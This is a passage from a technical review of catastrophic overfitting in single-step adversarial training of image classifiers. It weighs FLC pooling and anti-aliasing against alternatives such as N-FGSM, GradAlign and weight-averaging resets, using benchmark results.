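FLC pooling may also have failed in one run, since its results for Wide-ResNet-50-2 are consistent with two runs at about 38 percent and one at about 13. This layer adds no aliasing, so if that run did lose most of its robustness, something other than aliasing from downsampling must have caused it. None of the nine ASAP runs shows any sign of collapse. That is encouraging, but if two failures were distributed at random among nine unfiltered and nine ASAP runs, both would be in the unfiltered group almost a quarter of the time.

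The 2022 results are harder to attribute to chance. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 without early stopping, all 12 with the usual downsampling or a partial filter lost nearly all their robustness under AutoAttack, while all three with FLC pooling kept it. FLC pooling evidently helped a lot in that training setup. The 2023 results show that the benefit depends on how likely the unfiltered network was to collapse.

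### Whether aliasing has to disappear completely

BlurPool, the adaptive filter and wavelet pooling all reduce aliasing in typical use, but they did not prevent the collapse. One explanation is that an attacker needs only a little aliasing, so a filter must remove all of it. The other is that FLC pooling works through a property other than its removal of aliasing. It discards more fine detail than a small filter does, its sinc kernel spreads information across the whole feature map, and it smooths the gradients that pass back through it, which changes the FGSM attack used in training.

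Stronger anti-aliasing did not consistently delay collapse, though it should have if collapse depended on the amount of aliasing. Wavelet pooling did better than BlurPool on the PreAct-ResNet-18, although wavelet filters can be as weak as BlurPool's smallest. On the Wide-ResNet, all three partial filters did slightly worse under PGD than no filter. These are single runs of a partly random process, so they are also compatible with a threshold in the amount of aliasing.

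Grabinski and colleagues also tested in the 2022 paper whether FLC pooling discards too much information. They added a second path to the layer and combined its output with the FLC output. In one version, the second path subsampled the feature map in the usual way, which brings the aliases back. This network scored 38.30 percent under PGD, almost the same as the 38.41 percent with FLC pooling alone.

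In the other version, the second path kept only the high frequencies and then subsampled them, so everything it contributed was aliased. Let S be subsampling, and let P and H be filters that pass the low and the high frequencies. If P and H together pass everything, then

S(P(x)) + S(H(x)) = S(x)

The two paths add up to exactly the ordinary subsampled map, including its aliases. Yet this network scored 38.02 percent under PGD, while the network with ordinary downsampling collapsed.

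This is good but not conclusive evidence against the idea that aliasing must vanish entirely. The equation holds only if the layer adds the two paths at the same scale. The modified networks also had about a thousand extra weights, judging by their file sizes, and these may have weakened the second path during training. Measuring aliasing in the trained networks would settle the question.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested FLC pooling independently. It prevented collapse at 8/255 and reached 45.9 percent robust accuracy. Low-pass filtering the training images also prevented collapse, even though it leaves every stride in the network unfiltered. They conclude that the features responsible for collapse do not always come from high frequencies or aliasing.

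Their main experiment supports this by causing a collapse on purpose. They added a pattern v(y), which depended only on the image's class y, to every CIFAR-10 image:

x′ = x + β · v(y)

The patterns were coarse arrangements of +1 and −1, built from low-frequency waves, and β set their strength. Without them, FGSM training of a PreAct-ResNet-18 was stable at ε = 4/255 and 6/255. With them, the outcome depended on β:

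- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and stayed about as robust as before.
- When β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- When β was close to ε, the network collapsed.

In this last case, the patterns make ordinary classification easy but are not enough for robust classification. The network used both the patterns and the original image content before the collapse, but only the patterns afterwards, as an ordinarily trained network does. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore describe collapse as a shortcut that lets a network rely on easy features without learning the more complex ones that robustness requires.

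The sharp edges of these patterns contain some high frequencies, but most of the signal is coarse enough to pass through a low-pass filter. FLC pooling may work on natural images because many of their easy but fragile features are fine textures. If so, the benefit comes from removing those textures, whether or not they alias.

### Cures that leave downsampling alone

Wong and colleagues proposed an early fix in 2020, starting each FGSM step from a random point within the bound. Later that year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that networks trained this way still collapse at larger values of ε. According to Grabinski and colleagues' review, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found collapse in networks with a single convolutional layer, where downsampling between layers cannot be the cause.

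Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, GradAlign, targets the nonlinearity of the loss. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly altered copy, and adds a penalty proportional to

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

where η is the random change. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear. Computing the second gradient and training through it is expensive.

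N-FGSM (2022) takes little more computation than plain FGSM. It starts from random noise that can exceed the bound ε, takes one gradient step and does not clip the result. Other methods adjust the size of the step. The fast adversarial training paper *SORA* (2026) lists one from 2025 that chooses a step size for each image based on how similar the starting noise is to the gradient.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on identical architectures. They trained each method with label smoothing for 100 epochs, using three seeds, and chose the best checkpoint on held-out images. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

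| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| LIET, which removes label information from training | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

Several methods achieved good robustness without changing the downsampling layers, so eliminating aliasing is not necessary for successful one-step training. N-FGSM scored 11 points more than the PreAct-ResNet-18 with FLC pooling had in 2022, though some of that gap may come from differences in the training recipes. Even plain FGSM scored 37.28 percent in the benchmark, about the same as FLC pooling, although it needed weight averaging and an early checkpoint to avoid ending up with no robustness.

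These methods for preventing collapse can also fail. ELLE, another method that encourages a locally linear loss, scored 32.46 percent with a standard deviation of 25.27, so at least one of its runs must have failed badly. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, reached 50.10 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41 percent on CIFAR-100. FLC pooling might still be worth adding to one of the better methods. Comparing N-FGSM with and without FLC pooling, using the benchmark's recipe, would show whether the pooling helps when the training method already prevents collapse.

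### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features shared between classes, such as wheels, which help to recognise both cars and trucks. For each class, they calculated a vector of how much each feature contributes to that class's score on attacked images. They then computed the cosine between the vectors for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. A high total means the classes share many features.

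In fast adversarial training, this total rose along with robustness at first, then dropped to 2.1 when the network collapsed. With multi-step training, it was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. Wei and colleagues regard the loss of shared features as an underlying mechanism of collapse. As with aliasing, though, the total changes at the moment of collapse, so the change could be a consequence of the collapse rather than a cause. Ordinarily trained networks also have low totals, so a network that loses its robustness would be expected to have one too.

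**A bound on the loss.** You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the one-step attack but change what the network minimises. Let f(x) be the network's output scores and Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) the change that the attack causes in them. Because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is at most ½,

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + Δ · ∇L(f(x)) + ¼ ‖Δ‖²

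Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the scores. The right-hand side is You and Lee's training objective. Its first term rewards accuracy on clean images, its second penalises changes that raise the loss, and its third penalises any change in the scores. They report that training with this objective improves the robustness of existing fast methods and makes the loss smoother around each image.

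The bound applies only to the change δ that the attack found, so it doesn't limit the loss for a worse change that FGSM missed. The third term may still help, because it penalises a change in the scores even when the attack doesn't raise the loss. The method doesn't depend on downsampling.

**Hidden triggers.** *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to give a certain answer whenever a particular pattern appears. In a collapsing network, the FGSM perturbation would be the trigger. This could explain why the collapsed PreAct-ResNet-18 in the 2022 experiment was almost as accurate under FGSM (90.37 percent) as on clean images (90.81 percent). If so, FLC pooling might help by removing some fine patterns that can serve as triggers, whether or not they would have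 aliased.

**Drifting weights.** Pan explains collapse by the path of the weights during training. Alongside the current weights w, Pan kept a running average w̄ of past weights, which changes slowly. During the collapse of the current weights, the averaged network kept an accuracy of 44 to 46 percent under ten-step PGD. Pan then tested networks at intermediate points between the two:

w(α) = w̄ + α (w − w̄)

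As α went from 0 to 1, the training loss changed by at most 7.5 percent. Once the collapse had begun, robustness fell by 69 to 77 percent along the same path. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to return the network to the robust weights, and random variation between batches can move it away from them.

This explanation suggests resetting the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Pan combined this rule with a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. AutoAttack accuracy with the reset averaged 50.45 percent, about the same as for PGD training with weight averaging. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent.

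The final accuracy depends heavily on when the weights are reset. For one seed, a threshold of eight points gave a final accuracy of 50.61 percent, while a threshold of ten reset the weights one epoch later and gave 7.94 percent. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts away from the robust weights, and resetting to it gave only 38.34 percent. A stopping rule based on aliasing would have the same timing problem.

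Pan also looked for the layers responsible for the collapse. Restoring the most-changed fifth of the weights (by squared change) to their earlier values raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3 to 13.3 percent, compared with 40.9 percent before the collapse. The damage was spread across many layers, so the fault is probably not confined to the few strided layers. Aliasing could still increase at those layers because of changes elsewhere in the network. Measuring aliasing along Pan's path from w̄ to w would show whether it rises before, when or after robustness falls.

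### Longer training and larger perturbations

A method that seems to prevent collapse may only delay it, so it needs testing with long training and large perturbations. Random starts seemed to solve the problem until Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried larger bounds. In 2022, FLC pooling remained robust after 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, three times the length of the benchmark's schedule. There is less evidence on larger perturbations. Grabinski and colleagues trained at 8/255 on the small datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the independent result of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues is also for 8/255. The ASAP paper varied the strength of the attack only in testing. One Wide-ResNet-50-2 appeared to lose its robustness, which suggests that FLC pooling makes collapse at 8/255 less likely but doesn't rule it out. Training at 12/255 or 16/255 would show how far above 8/255 it still helps.
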